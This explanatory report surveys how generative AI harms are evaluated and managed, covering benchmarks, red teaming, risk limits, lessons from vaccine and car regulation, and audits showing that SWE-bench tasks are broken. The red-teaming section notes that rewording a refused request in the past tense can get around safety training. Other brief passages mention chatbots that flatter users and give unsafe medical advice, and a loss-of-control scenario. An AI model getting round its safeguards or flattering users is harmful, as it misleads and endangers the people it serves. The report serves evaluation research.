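# How mature are the methods for evaluating and managing generative AI harms?

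## What are generative AI harms, and how are they tested for and managed today?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, sound, video or software code, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing material. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer requests in ordinary language. Each system is built around a model, the trained program that turns an input into an output. It also includes an interface and often filters and other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

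The same chatbot may help one person with homework and another with a legal dispute or an illness, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty of testing to this open-endedness. It adds that the same input can produce different outputs, and that people may have long social exchanges with a chatbot, with effects that develop over time.

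### Harm, risk, capability and propensity

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish two-year-old. The right dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the liquid. If the chatbot names too large a dose and the parent gives it, the child may suffer liver damage. That injury is a harm, which means damage to people, organisations or society that a system causes or helps to cause. The wrong answer can lead to harm but doesn't always, since a parent who reads the label may catch the mistake.

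Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A chatbot that often recommends slightly too little paracetamol may pose less risk than one that very rarely recommends a fatal amount.

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up to do its best. To measure it here, a tester would give the chatbot the child's weight, the strength of the liquid, time to work through the arithmetic, and perhaps access to a dosing reference. Propensity is what the system tends to do in ordinary use, such as when the parent forgets to mention the weight or suggests a dose herself. The chatbot may ask for the weight or simply agree with her.

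A model's propensity for harmful behavior can increase without a noticeable change in its measured capability. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. High capability can also add risk. A model that is skilled at biology can give patients better answers, but it could also help someone make a weapon.

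### Three kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means that someone deliberately uses the system to cause harm. Criminals already use AI systems for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent, and attackers use them to break into computers. A fraudster could use the medical chatbot to write advertisements for a fake cure. The most serious concern in this group is that AI could help people with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with such weapons.

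A malfunction occurs when an AI system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Examples include the paracetamol overdose, invented facts and faulty code. Malfunctions are harder to catch in AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. An agent with access to a pharmacy account, for example, could order the wrong medicine before anyone checks, while a chatbot can only recommend it. Malfunctions also include loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

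Systemic harms arise from widespread use across society and the economy, and they can occur even when each answer is acceptable. Patients who consult a chatbot first for every complaint may gradually lose the habit of checking what it tells them. Bengio and colleagues include effects on employment and on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. They report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of the tens of millions of users of "AI companion" apps show patterns of increased loneliness.

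These categories overlap. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could count as a malfunction if it comes from a system that flatters its users, and as a systemic harm if it spreads through a population. Sorting harms this way is still useful because the remedies differ. A developer can ban a fraudster's account or correct a dosing error, but no single fix to a chatbot will resolve AI's effects on the labour market.

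It is also incomplete. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader list of six areas of harm, including misrepresentation of social groups, leaks of private information, and socioeconomic and environmental damage.

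### How evaluators look for harm

An evaluation is any systematic procedure that produces evidence about a system's capabilities, propensities or effects. Some evaluations are open-ended explorations. In others, which Weidinger and colleagues call directed, the evaluator picks a target, turns it into something observable, measures it and then judges the result against a standard. For the chatbot, the target might be dangerous dosing advice, and the evaluator might measure the share of answers that recommend more than the maximum dose for the child's weight. Deciding what share is tolerable is a value judgement that the measurement cannot settle.

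The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, an evaluator might ask several chatbots the same thousand medical questions and count the correct answers. Using the same questions makes the scores easy to compare. But a fixed list covers only the situations its makers thought of, and a multiple-choice question about paracetamol is very different from the half-finished message a worried parent might send.

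In red teaming, people or automated programs try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. They can change tactics as they go. For example, if a model refuses to give a dangerous recipe, a tester might ask again in the past tense, which researchers have shown can get around safety training. A red team's findings depend on its members, their instructions, their tools and the number of attempts, so Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a lack of findings as proof of low risk.

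Agents need a different kind of test, in which the evaluator gives the system a task and tools and examines what it does. The medical chatbot might have to renew a prescription in a mock pharmacy system, where the evaluator can see whether it picked the right drug and asked for permission first. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's full capability. An agent that fails with poor tools and one attempt may succeed with better tools and ten attempts, so a weak set-up can make a system look less capable than it is.

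Researchers recruit participants to study what people do with the output, which none of these methods shows. An uplift study compares people who have access to an AI system with people who have only a baseline, such as ordinary internet search. For example, one group of parents could work out a dose with the chatbot and another without it, and the difference in accuracy would measure the chatbot's effect. The same design can test whether AI brings novices closer to a dangerous goal, but researchers must then find a safe substitute for the real task.

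Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about a system's behaviour and effects once the public is using it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data on where organisations have installed a model, on how people use the resulting applications, and on incidents and wider effects. For the chatbot, this could mean counting dosing questions, sampling the answers and following up reports of poisoned children. Only monitoring provides evidence from actual use, but that evidence arrives after people have been exposed to the risk.

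### Three levels of examination

An evaluator also has to choose how much of an AI system's context to examine. Weidinger and colleagues proposed three levels in 2023: the capability of the system alone, human interaction with it, and its impact on the wider social systems around it.

This reasoning comes from safety engineering. In older industrial settings, engineers assessed how each component could fail and combined the results to judge the whole system. That approach is inadequate when people and software can interact freely, because an accident can result from the combination even when every part works as designed. For example, a chatbot may state the correct dose for one strength of paracetamol, and a parent with a bottle of another strength may follow it exactly and give the wrong dose.

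The 2023 paper uses misinformation as an example. Tests of the model alone can show how often it produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the application labels its content as artificial, so evaluators must study people. Damage to public knowledge also depends on factors such as fact-checking institutions and norms for sharing news. The paper describes an incident that involved all three levels. An AI-generated image circulated widely on Twitter, several news outlets falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. A test of the image generator could have shown that it made convincing pictures of explosions, but could hardly have shown that editors would publish one or that traders would react.

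For the medical chatbot, the first level covers the accuracy of its answers, including in different languages. At the second level, researchers would observe whether parents understand the advice and when they trust it too much. The third might involve records from poison centres, or a study of whether families with little access to doctors receive most of the wrong answers. Evaluators can work at all three levels at once, and some methods cover more than one. Red teaming, for example, shows what a system will produce and gives an idea of how much effort a malicious user would need.

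The levels are independent of the three kinds of harm, even though the word "systemic" appears in both schemes. Fraud, for example, is malicious use whether an evaluator tests a model's ability to write a scam message, measures how many people fall for it, or tracks losses across a country.

### From evidence to decisions

Risk management means finding risks and reducing them to an acceptable level. Ziosi and colleagues adapt ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, to advanced AI in five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. ISO 31000 defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so it covers opportunities as well as dangers. For the content of these stages, Ziosi and colleagues rely on a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk in terms of the probability and severity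 of harm to people.

During planning, the chatbot's developer sets out what the system is for, whom it may affect, and which unintended uses it can foresee. For example, parents will ask about doses even if the developer sells the chatbot as a writing assistant. The developer also decides how much risk it will accept. Suppose it sets a limit of ten children a month receiving a dangerous dose because of the chatbot (this figure and those that follow are invented).

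Identification means listing what could go wrong and how. One source of risk is a model that makes arithmetic mistakes, and another is a parent who leaves out the child's weight. The event is an overdose, and a possible consequence is liver damage. The list should also include existing controls, such as a reminder to ask a pharmacist, and how well they work.

Analysis estimates likelihood and severity. If parents ask a million dosing questions a month, one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and one parent in ten follows such an answer without checking, the expected number of children given a dangerous dose is

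1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 100 a month.

The three factors need different evidence. Tests of the model can measure the error rate, provided that the test questions resemble real ones. Estimating the share of parents who follow bad advice requires studies of people. The number of questions comes from usage data, which the company can only forecast before release. Ziosi and colleagues make the general point that capability test results cannot express risk on their own, and they find little guidance on combining them with other evidence.

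The next step is "risk evaluation", which in the ISO vocabulary means judging whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the estimate with the limit set during planning. The name is confusing because AI developers also use "evaluations" for benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, which belong to the analysis stage. Here the estimate of 100 exceeds the limit of ten, so the company must reduce the risk.

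This reduction is called mitigation. The company could make the chatbot ask for the child's weight and the strength of the liquid, take the dose from a vetted reference, and refuse to answer if either figure is missing. Measures like these, which lower the likelihood or severity of harm, are called safeguards. The company then repeats the analysis. If dangerous answers fall to one in 20,000 and parents behave as before, the estimate drops to five children a month, and the company may release the chatbot under its own rule. Someone outside the company might well think five is too many. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established mechanism for validating such developer decisions before release.

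In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, the plans in which a developer states which test results trigger which safeguards. The chatbot example used an estimate of harm as the trigger, but companies usually use a level of capability. They may also combine several safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses, or they may give a few users access first. Most of these arrangements remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

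Every stage after planning depends on measurement, and researchers have doubts about the measurements. In 2025 Weidinger and colleagues described the evaluation ecosystem as "not yet mature", partly because generative AI had only recently moved from research into everyday products. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, consider current risk management techniques to be improving but insufficient. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release results fail to predict how useful or risky a system is in real use. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which must either act before the evidence is conclusive or wait while harm may occur. They are more critical of research into metrics for AI capabilities and real-world impacts, which they say remains "immature and fragmented".

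## What would mature evaluation and management require?

In technology management, "mature" commonly describes either a method whose results people have good reason to trust or a company whose procedures are orderly and well documented. Generative AI needs both kinds of maturity, and each needs its own standard, because a company with orderly procedures may still run tests that measure the wrong thing.

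### From benchmarks to a science

In 2025 Weidinger and colleagues argued that AI evaluation should become a science, and they set out what that would take. Scientists can state their theories as hypotheses that a test could prove wrong. "This chatbot is safe for families" is too vague, because nobody has said what result would refute it. "When a parent leaves out the child's weight, the chatbot asks for it at least 99 times in 100" is testable, because a tester can send messages that omit the weight and count how often the chatbot asks for it.

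The instruments also have to be reliable and valid. Reliability means that repeating a measurement gives the same result. If a tester puts the same questions to an unchanged chatbot on three days and finds error rates of 0.1%, 2% and 0.5%, the developer cannot tell whether it has met a limit of 1%. External validity means that a result holds in real use. Construct validity means that a test measures the concept its makers say it measures. A multiple-choice exam on children's doses could be very reliable and still measure memory of a textbook, when the developer wanted to know whether the chatbot gives safe advice.

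Scientists also refine their instruments over time, as Weidinger and colleagues illustrate with the thermometer. Conflicting readings from early thermometers showed their makers that they needed a more dependable liquid, and calibrating the instruments then taught researchers more about temperature itself. Because no instrument was perfect, researchers compared results from several methods. AI researchers, by contrast, tend to produce fixed benchmarks quickly and expect them to lose most of their value within months.

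Weidinger and colleagues draw their other two requirements, metrics that track real-world performance and lasting institutions, from the history of older industries.

### Vaccines and the limits of trials

Drug developers test in stages, starting before any human trial, to limit how many patients they expose to an unknown danger. Aircraft designers start with simulations for the same reason. Problems found early are also cheaper to fix. But even a large trial can miss a rare harm, as the trials of the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines did.

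Myocarditis is an inflammation of the heart muscle. The original efficacy trials of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines reported no cases of it, according to the systematic review *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*. Cases appeared once millions of people had received the vaccines. Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, counted 1,626 cases that met the official definition among about 192 million vaccinated people, or 8.5 per million. At that rate, a trial that gave the vaccine to 20,000 people (a round number for illustration) would expect

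20,000 × 8.5/1,000,000 = 0.17 cases.

A trial would need about 350,000 vaccinated participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of myocarditis. A single case would also be weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, since people develop myocarditis without vaccination.

The US cases came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an early-warning database that two federal health agencies run together. Patients, parents, doctors and manufacturers can report any problem that follows a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine could plausibly have caused it. The raw reports are weak evidence, and an early case series, *Myocarditis and Other Cardiovascular Complications of the mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines*, cautions that they are voluntary and unverified. Physicians and other staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore checked 1,991 myocarditis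 reports against a case definition. They rejected 208 and could not settle another 157. Oster and colleagues then compared the confirmed cases with the rate expected from pre-pandemic insurance claims. Among males aged 16 and 17, they found 105.9 cases within a week per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine, against an expected 1.3.

Officials acted on this kind of evidence before the full analysis was out. In June 2021 the CDC estimated 66.7 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 17, and the American College of Cardiology's *Vaccine-Associated Myocarditis Risk in Context* (2022) notes that the estimates informed official decisions. Weidinger and colleagues report that a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for that group followed. The US Food and Drug Administration also required both manufacturers to update a warning that had been on the labels since 2021 (FDA,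 2025). As a condition of approval, the manufacturers had to study long-term effects on the heart.

VAERS deserves only part of the credit, since the first reports came from Israel in April 2021. The method also had unusual advantages, because officials knew how many doses people had received, doctors had a definition of the illness and a background rate to compare with, and symptoms typically began within days. Few AI harms are as easy to count. When a person slowly comes to depend on a chatbot, there is no dose to count and no agreed diagnosis. Incident reporting for AI also remains mostly voluntary.

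Evidence from use can improve the tests as well as the product. Weidinger and colleagues describe a federal database of medical device failures, some of which were linked to race. Those findings informed new guidelines on whom manufacturers should include in trials. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a similar process for AI that writes software. If monitoring shows that the code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it, testers should start checking whether people can read it.

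### Cars and the agencies behind the tests

Sometimes the concept itself has to change. The car industry first blamed drivers for crashes, and the response was driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. Crashes kept increasing, so attention turned to seat belts and vehicle design. "Crashworthiness" came to describe how well a car protects people in a crash, which made safety partly the manufacturer's responsibility. In Europe the term later included the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

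The same car could therefore be safe by the old definition and unsafe by the new one. This could also happen to the medical chatbot. Its developer might begin by counting wrong doses and later learn that parents misread some of the correct ones. Widening the definition of "safe advice" would then be an improvement, but the developer should also keep running the old test so it can compare new versions with earlier ones.

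Work of this kind takes money and many years, which is why Weidinger and colleagues emphasize institutions so much. They trace the Food and Drug Administration to a 1938 law and to campaigners including the chemist Harvey Wiley. Their chronology is loose, because Wiley's best-known experiments came decades before that law, but the experiments still illustrate their argument well. Wiley's team spent years studying how chemicals affected a group of volunteers, the "Poison Squad", and Weidinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could have done this without a central agency.

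The road-safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, grew out of a 1966 law for which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had campaigned. By 1985 Nader credited road-safety programmes with saving more than 150,000 lives. A 2015 report from the agency put the figure at 613,501 for 1960 to 2012. Both sources had a stake in the result, and the second count starts six years before the law, so both figures are rough at best. Nader attributed much of the success to enforcement. The agency regularly measured things such as braking and handling, and millions of defective vehicles and tires had been recalled by the early 1980s.

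AI testing is also getting too expensive for volunteers. Researchers could once run a standard language benchmark on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, running Stanford's HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

Both American agencies were created after the public had suffered a great deal of harm. Their history shows what a mature field looks like, but it isn't evidence that any industry matured before selling its products.

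### Deciding how much risk is too much

An organisation needs to set its risk limit before it sees the estimate. Otherwise, a company that calculates 100 dangerous doses a month can set its limit at 120.

Ziosi and colleagues give examples from two industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator, not the manufacturers, sets this limit. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Many safety standards require operators to reduce risks between two such limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

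Each of these limits combines severity, likelihood and a unit of exposure. Nobody can check the aviation limit by flying a new aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers have to calculate part of the answer. Nuclear engineers use a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. They pair this with an event tree, which starts from an initial fault and follows the possible outcomes. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million:

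1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The earlier estimate for the medical chatbot multiplied the share of dangerous answers by the share of parents who follow an answer without checking, which assumes the two are independent. If the chatbot's most dangerous answers are also its most convincing, more parents will follow them, and the estimate will be too low.

Some harms can't be quantified precisely. Risk management standards also allow descriptive scales, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. They name discrimination as a harm that is hard to estimate in any way. In such cases, a developer can still say in advance what evidence would make it hold back a release.

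A limit can also be relative. One principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system add no more risk than the existing ones. This works if the baseline stays fixed. But if every developer compares its new model with its own last model or a competitor's, the total risk can grow through small increases that each looked acceptable.

The developer then has to act on the comparison. If added safeguards cannot bring the risk under the limit, the developer does not release the system, or withdraws it if it is already in use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin, to allow for gains in capability after the test, for testing that fails to bring out the system's full capabilities, and for users who get around the safeguards. Under a limit of ten dangerous doses a month, an estimate of 9.8 would leave almost no room for any of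 these. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, IEC 31010, also recommends that independent reviewers verify the analysis and that the organisation later compare its predictions with what happened.

### Why a well-run company can still have bad tests

A maturity model is a staged scale for rating an organisation's practices. Such models are common in software development and cybersecurity, and Microsoft and Salesforce have published versions for AI ethics. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a model based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary recommendations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The model is meant to help companies close a gap between what they say and what they do. In 2022, 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, staff or public advocacy, but only 9%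 reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents.

The questionnaire has 60 statements under nine topics, covering NIST's four areas of activity: mapping risks, measuring them, managing them and governing the whole effort. One statement says that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias and fairness issues. An evaluator rates the company low, medium or high on three things:

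- **Coverage** is the share of NIST's relevant recommendations that the activity addresses.
- **Robustness** is how regular, systematic, well-staffed, well-funded and adaptable the activity is, and whether the main parts of the business take part.
- **Input diversity** is the range of people inside and outside the company who contribute.

A low rating is worth one point, a medium two and a high three. A total of nine points gives the top score of 5, eight gives a 4, six or seven a 3, four or five a 2, and three a 1. The evaluator must also supply evidence for each score. IEEE-USA's *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance* (2024) is so similar in design that it should not count as independent support for the approach.

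Suppose the chatbot's developer tests dosing advice every month with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Trained staff run the test under a written policy, with a good budget, and senior managers discuss the results. The company consults doctors, pharmacists and parents' groups, and it runs similar tests for every other risk on NIST's list. An evaluator could reasonably rate all three things high and award a 5. But every question states the child's weight and the strength of the liquid, which real parents often leave out. The chatbot answers all 1,000 questions correctly, yet it recommends overdoses to parents at home because it guesses the weight they left out.

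A parent on the panel might notice the problem, so broad consultation offers some protection. But none of the three ratings measures whether the test is valid. Even a statement about checking the company's own metrics would be scored on the same three grounds.

Dotan and colleagues acknowledge that a company could appear mature under their model and still perform poorly on harm. They left outcomes out deliberately, partly because NIST does the same and partly because concepts such as fairness depend so heavily on context that they wanted companies to choose their own measures. They add that companies can also game direct measures of harm. That is true, but a regulator can at least check a claimed poisoning rate against hospital records. They also expect evaluators to interpret the scoring in widely different ways, which makes the scores' reliability doubtful.

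These models are still useful for finding certain problems. A company that scores high on governance and low elsewhere may have written policies that nobody follows. A company that keeps no records and trains no testers is unlikely to produce good evidence for long. Orderly procedures help a company repeat sound tests, but they don't correct flaws in how a test was designed.

### Where the comparisons break down

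Chatbots differ from drugs, cars and aircraft in several ways, some of which make the older standards hard to apply.

A drug trial tests a medicine for a particular illness, while the developer of a general chatbot deliberately leaves its uses open. This is partly a difference of degree, since doctors also prescribe drugs for purposes that no trial covered. Open-ended use still makes limits hard to set. An hour of flight is a meaningful unit of exposure for any airliner, but a "conversation" may be a request for a limerick or a month of advice about suicidal thoughts, so one limit for all conversations would mean very little. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with the most dangerous settings, such as medicine and law, or with the most vulnerable people. That seems workable, provided that developers do not present those results as proof of general safety.

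Testers can handle variation from one run to the next by using larger samples, as medical researchers do when patients respond differently to the same pill. If one chatbot answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a test of 1,000 answers has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 20,000, a tester would need about 60,000 answers without a dangerous one, drawn at random from realistic questions. This is expensive but possible. Ziosi and colleagues point out that small changes in wording or set-up can also alter the results considerably. This problem is harder, because repeating identical questions will not reveal it.

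Products also change after release. A developer can update a model overnight, and another company can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Vaccines change too, though much more slowly. When the FDA updated its warning in 2025, it gave a separate myocarditis rate for the 2023–2024 formula instead of carrying over the original rate. AI developers could likewise tie each result to a specific version and set-up, and test again after any important change. But if a new version arrives every few weeks, slow studies of human users may describe a version that has already been replaced.

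The comparisons are weakest when people adapt to the system. Metal fatigue does not change in response to inspections, but a fraudster whom a chatbot refuses will try another wording. For deliberate misuse, cybersecurity is a better model than aviation because its analysts start from the attacker's point of view. Ordinary users also adapt. A parent who has received a hundred correct answers may stop reading the label, so the share who follow bad advice could rise even as the chatbot improves. An estimate made at release will miss this change, which only long studies and continued monitoring could detect.

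Developers must still meet the older standards. But evaluation cannot rely on testing before release as much as it does for drugs, so it must rely more on evidence gathered afterward.

### Seven criteria

We can condense the demands of measurement science and risk management into seven criteria for judging AI evaluation and management. Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, repeating an invalid test 60,000 times does not make it valid. An average across the seven would therefore be misleading.

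| Criterion | What a mature approach requires | How the medical chatbot's developer could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The test measures the concept in the developer's claim. | It tests recall of textbook doses and reports the score as "safe advice". |
| Reliability | Repeated measurements of the same version agree closely. | The error rate jumps tenfold when a tester rewords the instructions. |
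| Coverage | Tests include the most serious harms and the people most exposed to them, and the developer states what is missing. | It tests only in English, although many parents write in other languages. |
| Prediction of real use | Estimates made before release match what happens afterwards. | It predicts five dangerous doses a month, and poison centres find fifty. |
| Binding decisions | The developer sets limits in advance, based on likelihood and severity, and does not release a system that exceeds them. | It raises the limit from ten to 120 after seeing an estimate of 100. |
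| Independent checking | Qualified outsiders can examine the evidence and publish what they find. | It chooses the reviewer and can block an unfavourable report. |
| Feedback from use | Evidence of harm leads to changes in the product, the tests and, where necessary, the limits. | Complaints about overdoses reach customer service but never the testers. |

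## Do the tests measure what they are said to measure?

Validity and reliability come first among the seven criteria because the others depend on them. A risk limit does little good if developers compare it with a score that measures something other than that risk.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A tester can count wrong paracetamol doses, but "bias" and "harmlessness" are more like personality, because somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of them.

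### Four levels between a word and a score

Social scientists have measured contested ideas such as ideology and democracy for more than fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators face the same kind of problem and should borrow the same tools. They adapt a framework by Robert Adcock and David Collier that separates four levels:

- The **background concept** is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word.
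- The **systematised concept** is an explicit definition that ties the word to things somebody can observe.
- The **measurement instruments** are the procedures that produce the numbers, such as instructions for human annotators, automatic classifiers and scoring rules.
- The **measurements** are the resulting numbers.

The background concept of stereotyping, for example, covers ethnic jokes, stories in which every doctor is a man, and much else. Suppose two teams want to know whether a chatbot stereotypes nurses. They ask it for 200 short stories with one nurse in each, and 180 of the nurses are women. In the country as a whole, nine in ten nurses are women (all these figures are invented).

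One team defines stereotyping as exaggerating a real difference between groups, so it compares the stories with employment statistics and measures 90% − 90% = 0. The other team defines it as guessing a person's gender from their job, even if the guess is usually right, so it compares the stories with an even split and measures 90% − 50% = 40 percentage points. Both teams counted correctly, but the same stories show no stereotyping under the first definition and a great deal under the second.

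Research teams disagree about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues find that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, leave this question unresolved. Both benchmarks gave a general definition of a stereotype and, without making it more specific, relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own and possibly contradictory ideas of what a stereotype is. The resulting scores mix several definitions in unknown proportions.

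The right definition depends on the use. A school that offers the chatbot for careers advice might want an even split between male and female nurses, because an accurate picture of today's workforce could still discourage boys from nursing. A publisher illustrating a report on hospital staff might prefer a split that matches the employment statistics.

Teams that share a definition can still disagree about the instrument used to measure it, including whether a name such as "Robin" reveals a nurse's gender and who should read the stories. Wallach and colleagues note that sociolinguists know how to identify linguistic patterns, members of the group concerned bring experience, and crowdworkers cost less but need more training. Evaluators can settle many of these disputes by checking the instrument against the definition. Writing the definition down separately also lets nurses debate it without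 reading scoring code.

### What safety benchmarks turn out to track

Benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether this holds for 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by concept, and compared the rankings within each group. They then set aside four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from the median model and four whose results depended heavily on formatting.

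Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. For bias, refusal of harmful requests, and detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks was frequently near zero or negative. A high rank on one bias benchmark therefore did not reliably predict a high rank on another.

One widely used bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions about ambiguous situations. A passage might mention that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was higher by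 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for recent commercial releases, so a model could appear less biased because it had become better at reasoning.

Benchmark design also affected the results. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender bias across benchmarks.

Well-made benchmarks can agree only weakly if they define bias differently. The two nurse tests above, for example, could rank models differently even though each would be a fair test of its own definition. Desai and colleagues make this point too. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which may explain part of the link between BBQ and reasoning. Even if every benchmark is well made, one bias benchmark cannot support a claim that a model has "low bias".

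### How benchmark makers justify their tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how carefully researchers design language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

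About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which are meant to test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had contested definitions because they target ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

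Bean and colleagues show that taking test questions from a convenient source can give misleading results. A mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. The medical chatbot's developer made a similar mistake by using textbook questions that always stated the child's weight.

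When a second expert read 46 of the review's papers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also relies on what the papers report, so a sound benchmark described in too little detail would look worse than it is. The percentages are good evidence about research habits, but they do not show how many benchmarks give wrong results.

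### Broken questions in well-known benchmarks

Three audits in 2026 looked for wrong results directly, by inspecting individual test questions. All three concerned capability benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one problem asked for a change to how a tool displays type information, but its tests accepted only solutions containing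 a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed, and faulty problems are more common among failures, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image recognition. On one difficult benchmark, 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images that checkers had flagged as mislabelled. For SWE-bench Verified, the audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The true share could be higher, since an audit of failures will miss tests that are too lenient.

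If those 82 problems were impossible, a model that had not seen the problems or solutions before could score no more than about 84%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce parts of the original problems or solutions, which they had presumably seen in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, means that a higher score may reflect memory.

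OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher examined these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks, while a separate panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient, so the faults could lower or raise a score.

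The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the top score, so at least ten points came from tasks that do not properly test coding skill.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on bad tests, although the contamination it reported also casts doubt on the models' successes. Its criticism of the tests has some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the entire set, classifies 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable and reports that the maintainers did not reply when told of the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

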